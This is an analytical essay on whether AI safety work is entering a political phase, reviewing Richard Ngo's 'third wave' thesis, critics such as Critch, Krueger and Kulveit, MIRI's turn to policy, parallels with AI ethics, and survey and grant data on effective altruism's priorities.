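Ngo applied the same two factors to AI. He expects nearly everyone to become an "AI safety person" as AI improves, as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers already have. The argument will then be between people who all want AI to be safe but disagree about where the danger lies. Half of them may be making things worse, he said, and nobody knows which half. He described two camps:

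| | AI risk as anarchy | AI risk as concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying factor | Technology raises the returns to talent | Bureaucracy grows |
| Main fear | A small group, such as terrorists or a company, does enormous harm that nobody can control | A few officials, companies, countries or AI systems control everyone else |
| Remedy | Central control | Decentralisation and openness |
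| Supporters, according to Ngo | Democrats and East Coast elites | Republicans, West Coast elites and Musk |

The anarchy camp worries most about biological weapons. In the past, only one of the world's best biologists could have improved such a weapon, but in future anyone with a language model might be able to. The other camp worries about what a government or company could do with control over AI. Whoever controls Facebook's algorithm can nudge what people see, though outsiders will probably notice. A government or company that controlled the AI a whole country talks to could shape opinion much more flexibly.

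The two fears are real and worth separating, but they don't follow very neatly from the two factors. If anyone with a language model can make a biological weapon, talent has become less necessary rather than more rewarding. And if technology lets a few brilliant people run companies that reach billions of people, the returns to talent are a reason to fear concentrated power. A reader can therefore accept the division into camps but reject the model Ngo derives it from.

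It can also be hard to say which way power is moving. When OpenAI's image generator let anyone make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, the commenter Larks said an ability had passed from a few artists to everyone. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, said power had passed from the studio to a few AI companies. Both descriptions seem accurate.

Ngo thinks both camps have reasonable concerns, and he fears that AI safety will become as polarised as American politics. He proposes copying the American Constitution, whose framers made the parts of government check one another to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. An agency that can simply approve or veto new AI systems wouldn't be enough, because while it might reassure people who fear terrorists, it would alarm anyone who fears the agency. He argues that the checks and balances on AI have to become more robust as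 AI becomes more important.

He also distinguishes governing AI from "governance *with* AI". People now apply the existing tools of government to AI, which he thinks leaves them little choice beyond whether to stop. He would rather start from principles for how governments use AI. An AI system might make a government more efficient, for example, or give a neutral opinion in a political dispute. Ngo admits that he doesn't know what this would look like. Schmittendorf, who criticised much of the talk, liked the idea of AI advisers but asked who would build them. Unless outsiders could inspect such a system, its owners could rig it to produce rigorous-looking justifications for whatever policy they preferred.

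Noosphere89 raised a harder problem in reply to Ngo. Governments have so far needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can do all of this, rulers with selfish values may have little reason to keep everyone else alive, so institutions would have to share their citizens' values to a degree that none ever has. Checks and balances help only while the people enforcing them have some power of their own.

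### Partisan objections and Ngo's replies

Ngo told his audience that he leaned towards the second camp and that he had just argued online for a Republican victory in the 2024 election. Many readers thought these views had shaped the model. David Mathers, a commenter on the EA Forum, described Ngo's perspective as roughly "twitter-tech right=good" and worried that the prizes would pay people to say what Ngo already believed. Ngo called this a fair complaint and said it was roughly why he hadn't launched the prizes yet.

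Mathers also argued that the left has its own fear of concentrated power. Its technology critics object that a handful of companies have acquired enormous unaccountable influence, and its antitrust campaigners want to break them up. Many also dislike the state's security agencies. Most of these people were hostile to AI safety, so Ngo's description of Democrats inside the field might still have been accurate. But Mathers thought they could become allies of AI safety against the big AI companies. Titotal, who mostly reads left-leaning forums, reported that distrust of AI companies was common in almost all of them, even among people who think little of AI's abilities.

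In reply, Ngo agreed about corporate power. He thought the main conflict in the 2024 election had been between insiders and outsiders, and that insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. The government insiders he spoke to about AI were the most inclined to see the risk as anarchy, and he expected others to follow them, though he accepted that this might change. Dividing people into insiders and outsiders seems an improvement on the talk's division into left and right, but it is based on a few conversations.

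Other readers doubted that Musk believed in decentralisation. In the talk, Ngo had said that Musk wanted his company xAI to build a maximally truth-seeking AI and decentralise control over information. A LessWrong reader called Isopropylpod replied that Musk and other rich West Coast figures were the people who would gain from centralisation. The reader cited press reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had blocked claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said a new employee had done it. Ngo didn't think the incident proved that Musk was responsible. Another reader, habryka, also found the case ambiguous, but offered to bet at even odds that Musk would clearly endorse censorship of his critics or Trump's within a year.

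Ngo then conceded that he should have separated a group's political platform from what its members really want, and said he had been trying to describe the platform. A more accurate account of the motives, he wrote, would be that people support decentralisation until they can centralise power themselves. He thought this was probably a little too cynical about Musk, but he expected Musk's desire for power to win in the end. This weakens the model considerably, because if the second camp would also centralise power given the chance, the main difference between the camps may be which of them currently holds it.

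Gooen, who had complained of right-wing talking points, suspected that Ngo might be adopting them strategically. Ngo answered that the simpler explanation was that he was right-wing, "in the MAGA sense not just the libertarian sense". He also admitted that he enjoyed being contrarian, that several of his claims had been wrong or overstated, and that pressure to be more careful often left him unmotivated to write. He thought people should discount his views somewhat for this reason.

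Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, believed that nobody would have raised the same concern about a left-winger, and Mathers conceded that centre-left views would meet less resistance. There is some evidence that right-wing views are rare in these communities. *Making a conservative case for alignment* reports that fewer than 2 percent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in one survey identified as conservative. A movement with so few conservatives could easily misunderstand a Republican government, which is a reason to want someone like Ngo in it, though it doesn't make his graphs any better.

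### The method and the example

JWS, who welcomed the talk, wrote that Ngo's own politics were beside the point, because people could think about politics the way he recommends without accepting his conclusions. This seems right. Even with the correction about European growth, anyone who wants to change how a powerful government treats AI needs some idea of who will oppose the change, who will exploit it and what it will look like after the next election.

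Ngo's example shows how sociopolitical thinking can fail. A theory that covers everything since the Industrial Revolution can be made to fit almost any graph, so its author has little reason to check each one. Ngo contrasted sociopolitical thinking with quantitative thinking, yet one commenter exposed the weakest part of his argument with simple arithmetic. People who are good with numbers may be poor at noticing which political forces matter, but they are well placed to check whether a proposed force has had the effects someone claims.

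Arithmetic can't settle every dispute of this kind. Ngo found it remarkable that Musk had gained so much power by buying Twitter for $44 billion. Cullen, a commenter who works on AI policy, replied that gaining that power had also required Musk to first become the world's richest man, with a devoted following and a reputation as a visionary. Ngo thought that any new owner who loosened the site's rules on speech could have moved part of Silicon Valley towards Trump. Nobody can rerun the purchase with a buyer who lacks Musk's following and reputation. In such cases, the best anyone can do is probably to predict what will happen next.

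### Power-seeking and backlash

Ngo had already written a narrower and more convincing political analysis in 2024, while working at OpenAI. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, prefer to hire and fund people who share their worries, and try to stop the release of some research and models. Ngo accepts that nobody can achieve anything without doing some of this. He thinks AI safety does it more than other causes because its members focus on consequences, feel that time is short, and concentrate on elites.

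Outsiders can't easily check people's motives, so they judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it. A company that wants to keep its model secret for profit is making the same request as a researcher who wants it kept secret for safety. Ngo argues that the result is backlash, and his examples include hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, and a movement to speed up AI through open-source development.

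In that last example from the 2024 post, one camp's attempts at control help to create the other, whereas the two-factor model treats each camp as a response to a long historical trend. The post's account explains the quarrel over open models better because it refers to particular proposals, and people's reactions to them, that readers can check.

Ngo advised seeking legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power. He also thought decision-makers' competence mattered more than whether they already worried about AI, since the risks would become harder to ignore and the decisions more confusing.

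People still disagree about how much of the backlash was avoidable. JWS thought AI safety advocates had made needless enemies by failing to appreciate open-source developers' fear of concentrated power. Cullen, who had been a lead author of a paper proposing licences for the most advanced AI, replied that the paper had acknowledged all the main points of its best-known open-source critic, and that the critic simply found licensing abhorrent. Cullen thought that anyone who tries to influence policy will make some people angry. JWS answered that advocates' behaviour still affects how angry people become and whether they might have been allies. Both can be right, but an advocate who treats all anger as avoidable will end up proposing nothing.

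A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* accepted its facts but rated it zero. The reviewer argued that Americans are so thoroughly sorted into two political groups that any prominent issue becomes partisan, at least without electoral reform such as proportional representation. Advocates need public attention to get laws passed, but attention brings polarisation, and being more cooperative won't remove that trade-off. If this is right, Ngo's hope of bridging the two camps depends on electoral changes that AI safety researchers are unlikely to bring about.

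### From a political model to a political programme

Ngo's later writing became more openly partisan. Ngo (2025), in *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics*, presented three right-wing positions that he thought people severely underrated, given the prospect of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). One starts from Nathan Cofnas's highly contested claim that left-wing egalitarianism dominates intellectual life only because differences in cognitive ability between groups are taboo. One reader objected that advanced AI would require large-scale redistribution, which right-wing governments usually oppose. Another preferred classical liberalism, which they considered the only framework with a chance of producing a stable consensus. A reader also asked whether it was useful to call the ideas right-wing, since the label made even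 discussing them a political statement.

Ngo reports in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that in 2026 Resolution, an alignment research organisation, offered him a job and then withdrew it, fearing that his published opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. He had told Resolution about a politics course he planned to run. Its topics included racial differences in IQ, the feminisation of academia and anti-white racism, along with much that wasn't right-wing. He says one of the people who made the decision was more concerned about his tweets than about the course, and said that equivalent left-wing tweets would have led to the same result.

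Ngo's defence most fully explains why he thinks politics matters to alignment. He thinks academics' failure to take AGI seriously is related to how universities have changed over the past century. He says colonialism is probably the best example of more capable groups disempowering less capable ones, and thinks discussions of AI risk would be less vague if people studied such conquests honestly. He also argues that populism surprised almost all intellectuals because of intellectual taboos, and that people in AI governance alienated Trump's supporters by siding with the Democrats. In the 2024 talk, Ngo presented sociopolitical thinking as something for people who wanted to act on a large scale. By 2026, he also expected evidence from economics, sociology and politics to improve technical research, because he thinks the same principles of agency apply to a mind, a company and a state.

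The argument about conquest is much stronger than the others, since a historian could study how small forces defeated empires without taking a position on American politics. The course needs more defence than Ngo gives it, because evidence that taboos can do harm doesn't show that breaking a particular one will help anyone understand AI.

Some critics objected more to Ngo's conduct than to his theories. One said that he had shared a post from an account that celebrates deportations, and another called that account's posts outright bigotry. Ngo conceded that they weren't tasteful but declined to call them reprehensible. He argued that modern liberals have given up so much ground to the left that people now use liberal norms to serve illiberal ends. He admitted that he should have criticised Trump more, for example over corruption, and that he had for a time lashed out more than he now endorsed.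 This admission matters more than his mistake about European growth because his case for the third wave relies on integrity in politics, and he had held one side to a standard that he didn't apply to the other.

He has most recently criticized AI safety itself. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers helped the leading AI companies advance in the name of safety. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to that retrospective, quotes four current strategies that he expects to repeat past mistakes. One is trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously, which many people would consider the obvious step in a political phase. Another is giving up clear thinking about politics for the sake of conformity.

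When Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's board in 2026, Ngo resigned his membership of Constellation, an office shared by several AI safety organisations. He wrote that the community could not reliably improve the world until it became much better at handling adversaries, and that its members avoided conflict with the companies because they wanted to stay close to power. This is compatible with his call for cooperation in 2024, when he warned people not to seek control over others. That warning doesn't require them to keep quiet about what others do. Open criticism can also provoke a backlash, though probably a milder one when the critic has just given up influence rather than gained it.

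## Do other writers agree that politics now matters more than technical or philosophical work?

Several writers have argued for a turn toward social or political work without relying on Ngo's history. Most of them want technical research to continue as well, and some want researchers to choose their technical work differently because of politics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has come closest to replacing technical research with political work, for reasons quite different from Ngo's.

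### The same research in different hands

Critch (2024), an AI researcher, argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that not every advance in AI safety or alignment is certain to help humanity, and that the same is true of every other technical field, though many researchers would like to find an exception. He thinks the effect of an idea depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An AI system that obeys its users will also obey a user who wants help building a dangerous AI system, and a truthful one will answer that user's questions truthfully. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models, which can also help them build more powerful models sooner.

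Critch adds that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring advanced AI closer, because a company can sell a system that does what people want. Researchers therefore can't assume that working on safety makes people safer. An earlier arrival could still be safer than a very late one, because by then there may be a huge stock of computer chips for advanced AI to exploit all at once.

Ngo's history of the AI companies in *What just happened?* contains a good test case. Several of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements, were working on alignment. OpenAI used the technique to train InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. By that measure, the technique improved the product more than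 making the model about 135 times bigger.

Beth Barnes, another researcher, noted that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please these same raters, so the comparison probably makes it look better than it is. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. The case shows that alignment research can improve a product, which is a weaker claim than Critch's "almost always".

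One reader objected that Critch's conclusion depends on which danger is greater. If AI that nobody can control had a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI that obeys somebody had a 10 percent chance, research that makes AI obedient would be worth doing even if the researcher had no idea who would use it. This is a fair objection, but the 10 percent is an estimate of what people would do with obedient AI, so the researcher is still using a model of society, though a crude one.

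Another reader proposed an exception for technical work that alerts the public, such as showing how easily people can strip the safeguards from an open model. Someone answered that this work helps only because the researchers publish it. A disreputable company could privately use the same findings to remove the safeguards. That seems to support Critch, who doesn't want anyone to read his post as for or against a particular area of research. He wants technical staff to work out how others will apply their ideas, so he is asking for political thinking within technical work.

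In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argues that success in alignment would not settle whom an AI system should obey. If it obeys its developer, the developer gains an extreme amount of power. If it obeys whoever is using it, the result may look more like anarchy. Ngo attributes these two fears to rival political camps, but Krueger derives them from a design choice rather than a theory of history.

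Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger". A company has little reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, and the company has a strong reason to release it before anyone understands how it works or can trust it. Partial progress in alignment could therefore increase the risk for a while. Because the company collects the profits while everyone shares the danger, it may release the system even when most people would rather it waited.

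### Aligned systems and lost influence

Critch and Krueger are mainly concerned with what people will do with AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that nobody has to intend, in which people gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and other large systems. They argue that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or openly hostile AI systems.

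A firm might replace most of its staff with AI systems because its competitors have done so. Its former staff would then have less money to spend, so other firms would give less weight to what they want. The former staff would also pay less tax, and a government would have less reason to listen to them if it got most of its revenue from AI companies. All this could happen while the AI systems did exactly what they were asked, and each firm may have no better option.

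*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which AI's effects on the labour market leave people unable to afford basic necessities. It classes the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents. This makes it hard to prevent, because there is no single faulty system to repair. Much of the work has to happen later, in how a society introduces AI and provides for people who lose their jobs.

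Kulveit and colleagues recommend comprehensive regulation and international coordination, but also data collection and new fundamental research. The problem they describe is largely societal, yet they don't think existing political knowledge is enough to address it.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines their scenario alongside one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It finds that such gradual scenarios assume that progress in AI continues without interruption. Politics might interrupt that progress. People who lose their jobs usually keep their votes, at least for some years, and might use them to stop the process before they lose all their influence. A slow disaster gives people more time to react than a sudden one, although it may also be harder to notice.

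Writers also disagree about whether AI safety should cover systemic harms. *Risk of What* would extend the field from physical to psychological harm, but no further. Safety engineers identify, analyse and evaluate particular risks, which they can't do for everything that might go wrong in a society. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include social harms, such as surveillance and economic damage, and want researchers who study them to take part in political discussions of AI safety. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because somebody should study AI's effects on society even if safety engineers can't assess them.

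### The case for a broader public

Ngo directed his advice at people who already work on AI safety. In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field also needs many more ordinary people, because it can't win by itself.

For years the field dealt mainly with researchers, executives and officials. It had a reason to avoid publicity, since talking about very powerful AI might encourage people to build it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But the industry now has far more money. One network of pro-AI political funds has reported raising over $75 million, while a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

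Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's power unless it allies with groups that have their own power, such as workers and voters. These groups are more likely to care about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. In a 2025 survey, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, who runs a charity that explains this risk to ordinary people, shares the field's main concern but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

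The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He fears that a movement trying to address everybody's concerns will end up dropping existential risk. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

American opposition to data centres is some evidence for both sides. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from that July in which 70 percent of registered voters opposed having a data centre in their community. In March, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill to stop the building of AI data centres until AI was safe and effective, workers shared in the gains, and the centres would not raise electricity prices or damage communities or the environment.

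McCoy could point out that safety appears in a bill that many people might support. Leicht could answer that safety is only one of the bill's several conditions. If the companies built their own power stations and paid compensation to the neighbours, many supporters might lose interest. The poll doesn't settle this, because people can object to a data centre near their home and still be happy with AI.

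In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) of the campaign group ControlAI rejects indirect approaches and says that campaigners simply need to get people's attention and then inform them. ControlAI advertises to the public and emails politicians it has never met. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have supported its campaign on superintelligence, the risk of extinction and binding regulation. Alfour says the people who advised ControlAI to concentrate on current issues were wrong.

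This is good evidence that a campaigner can discuss extinction with politicians and be taken seriously. It is weaker evidence that lawmakers will pass laws, since they risk little by supporting a campaign and those who agree to a briefing may already be sympathetic. It also doesn't show what would bring thousands of people to a protest, which is what Sherman and McCoy want to know.

Some people want the public to participate whether or not it helps the field achieve its goals. In *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, the AI safety group AISIG starts from the political theorist Robert Dahl's view that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal chance to take part in making it. AISIG argues that since AI will affect nearly everyone, a few companies shouldn't decide what counts as safe. It wants to combine public participation with technical expertise, and suggests assemblies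 of randomly chosen citizens who learn about AI before they discuss policy.

Wider participation can also improve the technical work. A blog from the Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of car designers who based seat belts and crash test dummies on the average male body, which left women less well protected. Better dummies are a technical fix, but someone first had to notice that the designers had left women out.

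### MIRI changes its strategy

MIRI was once about as far from politics as an organisation in this field could be. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares described its research in 2015 as guided by the question of what we still couldn't solve if the problem were far simpler. MIRI later kept its research private by default because it feared helping others build more powerful systems.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It gave two main reasons. It thought alignment researchers were extremely unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that public discussion had changed enough since the release of ChatGPT that governments might now be willing to regulate AI seriously. It hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

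MIRI's leaders have since become public campaigners. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer reports that they met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and that Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest the following month. In Transformer's interpretation, they had reluctantly realised they couldn't succeed alone.

MIRI's shift to politics fits Ngo's dates well, but its reasons only partly fit his explanation. Ngo thinks people need to understand politics because the field has become influential. MIRI shifted largely because it expected its technical approach to fail. A group that had reached the same conclusion in 2010 would have had a similar reason to look for another approach, but the change in public discussion made politics look like a promising one in 2023.

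MIRI's reasoning also differs from Critch's. Critch thinks that technical research can succeed and still do harm, while MIRI favours politics over technical work mainly because it expects the research to take too long. If a halt gave researchers several more decades, they could return to the technical problem. The political route may also be very difficult, since Transformer considers an international treaty relatively unattainable at present.

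### A similar story about AI ethics

People who study bias and injustice in AI had already told a story like Ngo's about their own field. Carly Kind, who directed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, described three waves in *The term 'ethical AI' is finally starting to mean something* (VentureBeat, 2020).

Philosophers dominated the first wave, in which companies and other bodies published 74 sets of ethical principles or guidelines between 2016 and 2019. Computer scientists led the second, trying to measure and correct unfairness after studies found, for example, that facial recognition software from Microsoft and IBM made more mistakes with women and people of colour. The third wave, which Kind saw emerging in 2020, was about power and justice. A Dutch court had stopped a fraud-detection algorithm, British students had protested against grades set by another algorithm,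 and Amazon and IBM had suspended sales of facial recognition.

Kind and Critch have very different concerns, but they object to purely technical work for much the same reason. If engineers make facial recognition equally accurate for everyone, they remove one injustice but also give the police a better tool for watching minorities. Their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but it doesn't show that fields have to reach this conclusion in the same order.

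The two histories closely match only in their last step. Kind's second wave began during her first, and one of the investigations that prompted the second came out in 2016. Her sequence took about four years, compared with about seventeen for Ngo's. Ngo's middle wave is about building organisations rather than technical fixes.

The simple explanation for that step is that when few people use a technology, its critics mostly have ideas to discuss. Once companies and governments use it on millions of people, some of those people go to court or vote, and politicians become involved. This should happen in both fields because they are responding to the same technology and often the same companies, so they aren't two independent examples of a general law. Critics have also carried the argument from one field to the other. In 2023, *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, called the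 prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate.

The division into three phases looks like a storytelling device. *Second wave of AI ethics* (2020), a blog post published two months before Kind's article, counted only two. Samsung Next's page *Responsible AI Founders* describes a second wave much like Kind's, but its third wave is practical support for machine learning developers, which suits a company that invests in start-ups. Kind, Ngo, and Beard and Torres also end with the approach they favour. For Beard and Torres, this is a wave of existential risk studies that looks at whole systems. Ending this way makes the earlier approaches look like preparation for the right one.

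Kind soon criticised her own account. In VentureBeat's *How to create space for ethics in AI* (December 2020), she wrote that it had been "an optimistic vision" rather than a disinterested observation. She now thought it overly simplistic at best and naive at worst. Google had just dismissed Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist best known for technical work on bias, after she criticised large language models. Kind realised that she had been unfair to researchers like Gebru, who could threaten a company's power by doing technical work inside it. Kind's original scheme placed Gebru's research in the second wave even though its effects belonged to the third.

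### Speed, methods and philosophy

Political work is of little use if AI advances faster than governments can respond. Noosphere89, who commented on Ngo's talk, raised the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own software, getting better at it each time, without waiting for new chips. Suppose AI takes a year to double its abilities, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The next three doublings would take six months, three months and six weeks, so all four would fit within two years. If a government took two years to pass a law, the systems it was written to regulate would already be obsolete.

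Noosphere89 therefore thinks that some people should prepare for AI safety to become a mainstream political issue, but that technical plans shouldn't depend on it. Ngo has since written that he doesn't expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, though he acknowledges that several prominent safety researchers take the idea seriously. They disagree about a forecast, and someone unsure about it has a reason to support both political and technical work.

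The argument still allows for early political work, since governments that will be too slow once the acceleration begins need to pass the important rules beforehand. But Noosphere89 thinks that AI governance advocates acted too early, before most people were frightened of AI, and so helped to polarise the issue. Noosphere89 agreed with a suggestion that the pause letter of March 2023 should have waited until the spring of 2026. Advocates have to act after the public becomes worried but before governments can no longer keep up, and there may not be much time in between.

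Political solutions also need technical methods. A law against releasing AI systems that could help someone make a biological weapon depends on a reliable test for whether a system could. Countries that agree to a pause need a way to detect cheating and, eventually, to tell whether it's safe to resume. One reader of Critch's post agreed that people can misuse alignment research but thought this was no excuse for not doing it. Having refused to contribute to advanced AI would be little comfort if it arrived anyway and nobody knew how to align it.

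Philosophy may be even harder to replace. *Wei Dai's Shortform* lists risks that would remain even if AI systems never seized control. Dai, a longstanding participant in these debates, thinks at least one of them will probably stay unsolved unless people pause AI for a long time, perhaps decades.

A parliament could ban making conscious machines suffer, but a court couldn't apply the law without some way to tell which machines are conscious, and philosophers have not agreed on one. To protect people from very persuasive AI, we may also need to distinguish arguments that persuade because they are good from those that persuade for other reasons. For philosophical questions, Dai thinks this may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He also suspects that advanced AI, or the economy it creates, will naturally favour the concentration of power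 and that there may be no good solution.

Dai sees politics as essential but limited. Governments could provide the decades that philosophical work needs, but they can't settle a question like what consciousness is by voting. He thinks the main purpose of a pause is to give this slow intellectual work a chance to finish, which is the opposite of the view that the time for philosophy has passed.

Another objection is that perhaps nobody can do sociopolitical thinking well enough to rely on it. A commenter on *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* (the range of ideas the public will tolerate) has often seen people who are good at programming assume that society is orderly enough to manipulate, but considers it highly chaotic. If so, that is a serious problem for Ngo's search for deep levers, but much less of one for a campaigner who just tells lawmakers what worries her.

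### Working with money and power

The reply to Ngo that calls for "pragmatisation" came out on 1 September 2026. It responds to the part of *What just happened?* in which he proposes new norms for alignment researchers, not to his talk about the third wave. He wants researchers to act as if they were choosing for many people besides themselves, and to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, so that others can notice when those beliefs turn out to be false. He also wants them to be willing to move away from money, prestige or power.

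The reply's author agrees with Ngo that the field has been politically naive but fears that his remedy would turn it inwards just as governments become willing to act. The author would rather divide the field into intellectual, political and capital arms. Researchers in the intellectual arm could keep the norms Ngo wants, while people in the other two would sell their ideas to officials and investors. They would learn from the nuclear and biotechnology industries, which have experience of catastrophic risk, and from specialists in financial crises and epidemics. Insurers already price hazards, for example, so a law that made AI companies pay for the risks they create could give those companies a financial reason to be careful.

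This is clearly a proposal for politics as well as technical and intellectual work. A commenter on Ngo's post, whom another commenter calls Jan, also gives it some support. Jan recalls that in early 2023 his research group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts, and decided not to publish these ideas. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Jan thinks that most people can't make such sacrifices for long without finding reasons to believe the more rewarding choice is also the right one, so it would be better to change what the field rewards.

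One reply to Jan was that someone who really expects AI to kill everyone should find it easy to turn down a few million dollars to speed up its development. Ngo replied that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would make refusing easier for others. Their example may be enough for researchers who already have savings and a reputation, but it won't provide anyone with an income.

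It is harder to see how the reply's intellectual arm could keep its authority over the other two, as the author hopes. The people with money and political connections would decide which research to fund and which findings to pass on, and the author doesn't explain why they would listen to unwelcome advice. The author is right that even a flawed regulator affects the world more than a blog post with better norms. But the researchers who joined OpenAI to make AI safe also affected the world a great deal, and Ngo complains that they did so by making it more powerful.

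## Do figures on money, people and public attention match the claimed phases?

If a movement entered a new phase, figures should show a lasting break around that time. A quantity might jump to a new level and stay there, take a different share of some total, or start growing at a different rate. For West's and Ngo's schemes, the breaks should come around 2013, 2017, and 2022 or 2023. Steady growth through one of these years counts against a boundary there, even if the quantity ends up many times larger.

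The 2013 boundary is the hardest to test because surveys of effective altruists' priorities go back only to 2015 and the public record of grants starts only in 2012. The other two boundaries have better evidence, though most of it comes from volunteers and from organisations reporting on themselves.

### What effective altruists prioritise

In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause among people who answered the effective altruism movement's survey. By 2024, AI risk had caught up. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that about 70 percent of respondents considered each of the two a top or near-top priority. AI risk was a top priority for 35 percent, global health for 30 percent, and animal welfare for 21 percent.

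The surveys show this change happening more gradually than West's table, which records it as a switch of flagship cause in 2017. Ratings of AI risk rose steadily from the time the survey first included it. In 2019, two years into West's longtermist wave, *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* still had global poverty first, climate change second and AI third. AI had been ahead of climate change the year before, although the gap in 2019 was small. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, found global poverty and AI risk rated highest in 2022, with biosecurity close behind, so AI was already near the top when West's third wave began.

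Pedersen and Moss see phases in these ratings. Global health led in 2015, most causes then gained support until 2020, and from 2022 to 2024 the ratings spread apart, with only AI and animal welfare still rising. Their main turning point, 2020, isn't a boundary in West's scheme or Ngo's. Some of their explanations don't fit the dates. They suggest the war in Ukraine may have contributed to the peak in 2020, but Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022. They also mention FTX as a reason for less activity and money from 2021 onwards, but FTX didn't collapse until November 2022.

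Many individuals did change their minds. According to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42 percent of respondents had switched causes since joining the movement. Of those, 57 percent had moved away from global poverty and 54 percent towards the long-term future, or nearly a quarter of all respondents in each case. This is a large shift, but it could have happened at any time since they joined.

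An average can also change because different people answer. The survey is voluntary, and people who have left effective altruism mostly won't fill it in. In 2024, highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9 percent of resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7 percent among the less engaged. If the two groups were equal in size and wanted roughly 40 and 30 percent, the average would be 35. If half of the less engaged people then left, the average would rise to about 37 without anyone changing their mind. This effect is fairly small, so such departures probably explain only part of AI's rise.

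The survey gives less support to longtermism as the name of a phase. Respondents in 2024 were neutral on average about whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, but their answers formed two peaks, showing a divided movement. Between 2022 and 2024, agreement fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while AI's rating rose. People who care about the long term still rate AI more highly. But if the survey were the only evidence, "the AI wave" would be a better name than "the longtermist wave".

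Changes in the survey questions make comparisons over longer periods risky. In 2022, the researchers averaged people's ratings of several causes to get a longtermist score. In 2024, they asked people to divide the movement's resources directly, and the average shares were about 37 percent for people alive now, 35 percent for longtermist causes and 24 percent for animals. Pedersen and Moss warn against treating the second measure as a continuation of the first. They also report an average of 10 percent for other causes, which would bring the total above 100 percent.

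### Where the grants went

Effective altruists' money stayed with global health for longer than the phrase "longtermist wave" suggests. *Historical EA funding data* (2022), one effective altruist's tally of public records, counts $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, of which $1.6 billion, or about 63 percent, went to global health. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made its first longtermist grant in 2015. Even for 2022, when FTX was giving money away quickly, the tally projected only about $200 million for longtermism and catastrophic risks, compared with around $400 million for global health in 2021.

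The largest change in AI safety funding came two or three years after the start of the third wave. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in the first part of 2026. Commitments can take several years to pay out, but the rise in AI safety commitments is still the sharpest break in any of these series.

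A cause can lose ground in one sense and gain it in another while this happens. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50 percent. Taking the total as exactly $1 billion and the increase as exactly 50 percent gives a total of about $667 million for 2024. Subtracting the AI commitments leaves the money for everything else:

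| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field building | $168 million | $351 million | +109% |
| Everything else | $499 million | $649 million | +30% |
| Total | $667 million | $1,000 million | +50% |
| Share for everything else | 75% | 65% | –10 points |

The other causes' share of the total fell by ten percentage points, but they received about $150 million more. The amounts are approximate, partly because Coefficient Giving may count "committed" and "directed" money slightly differently.

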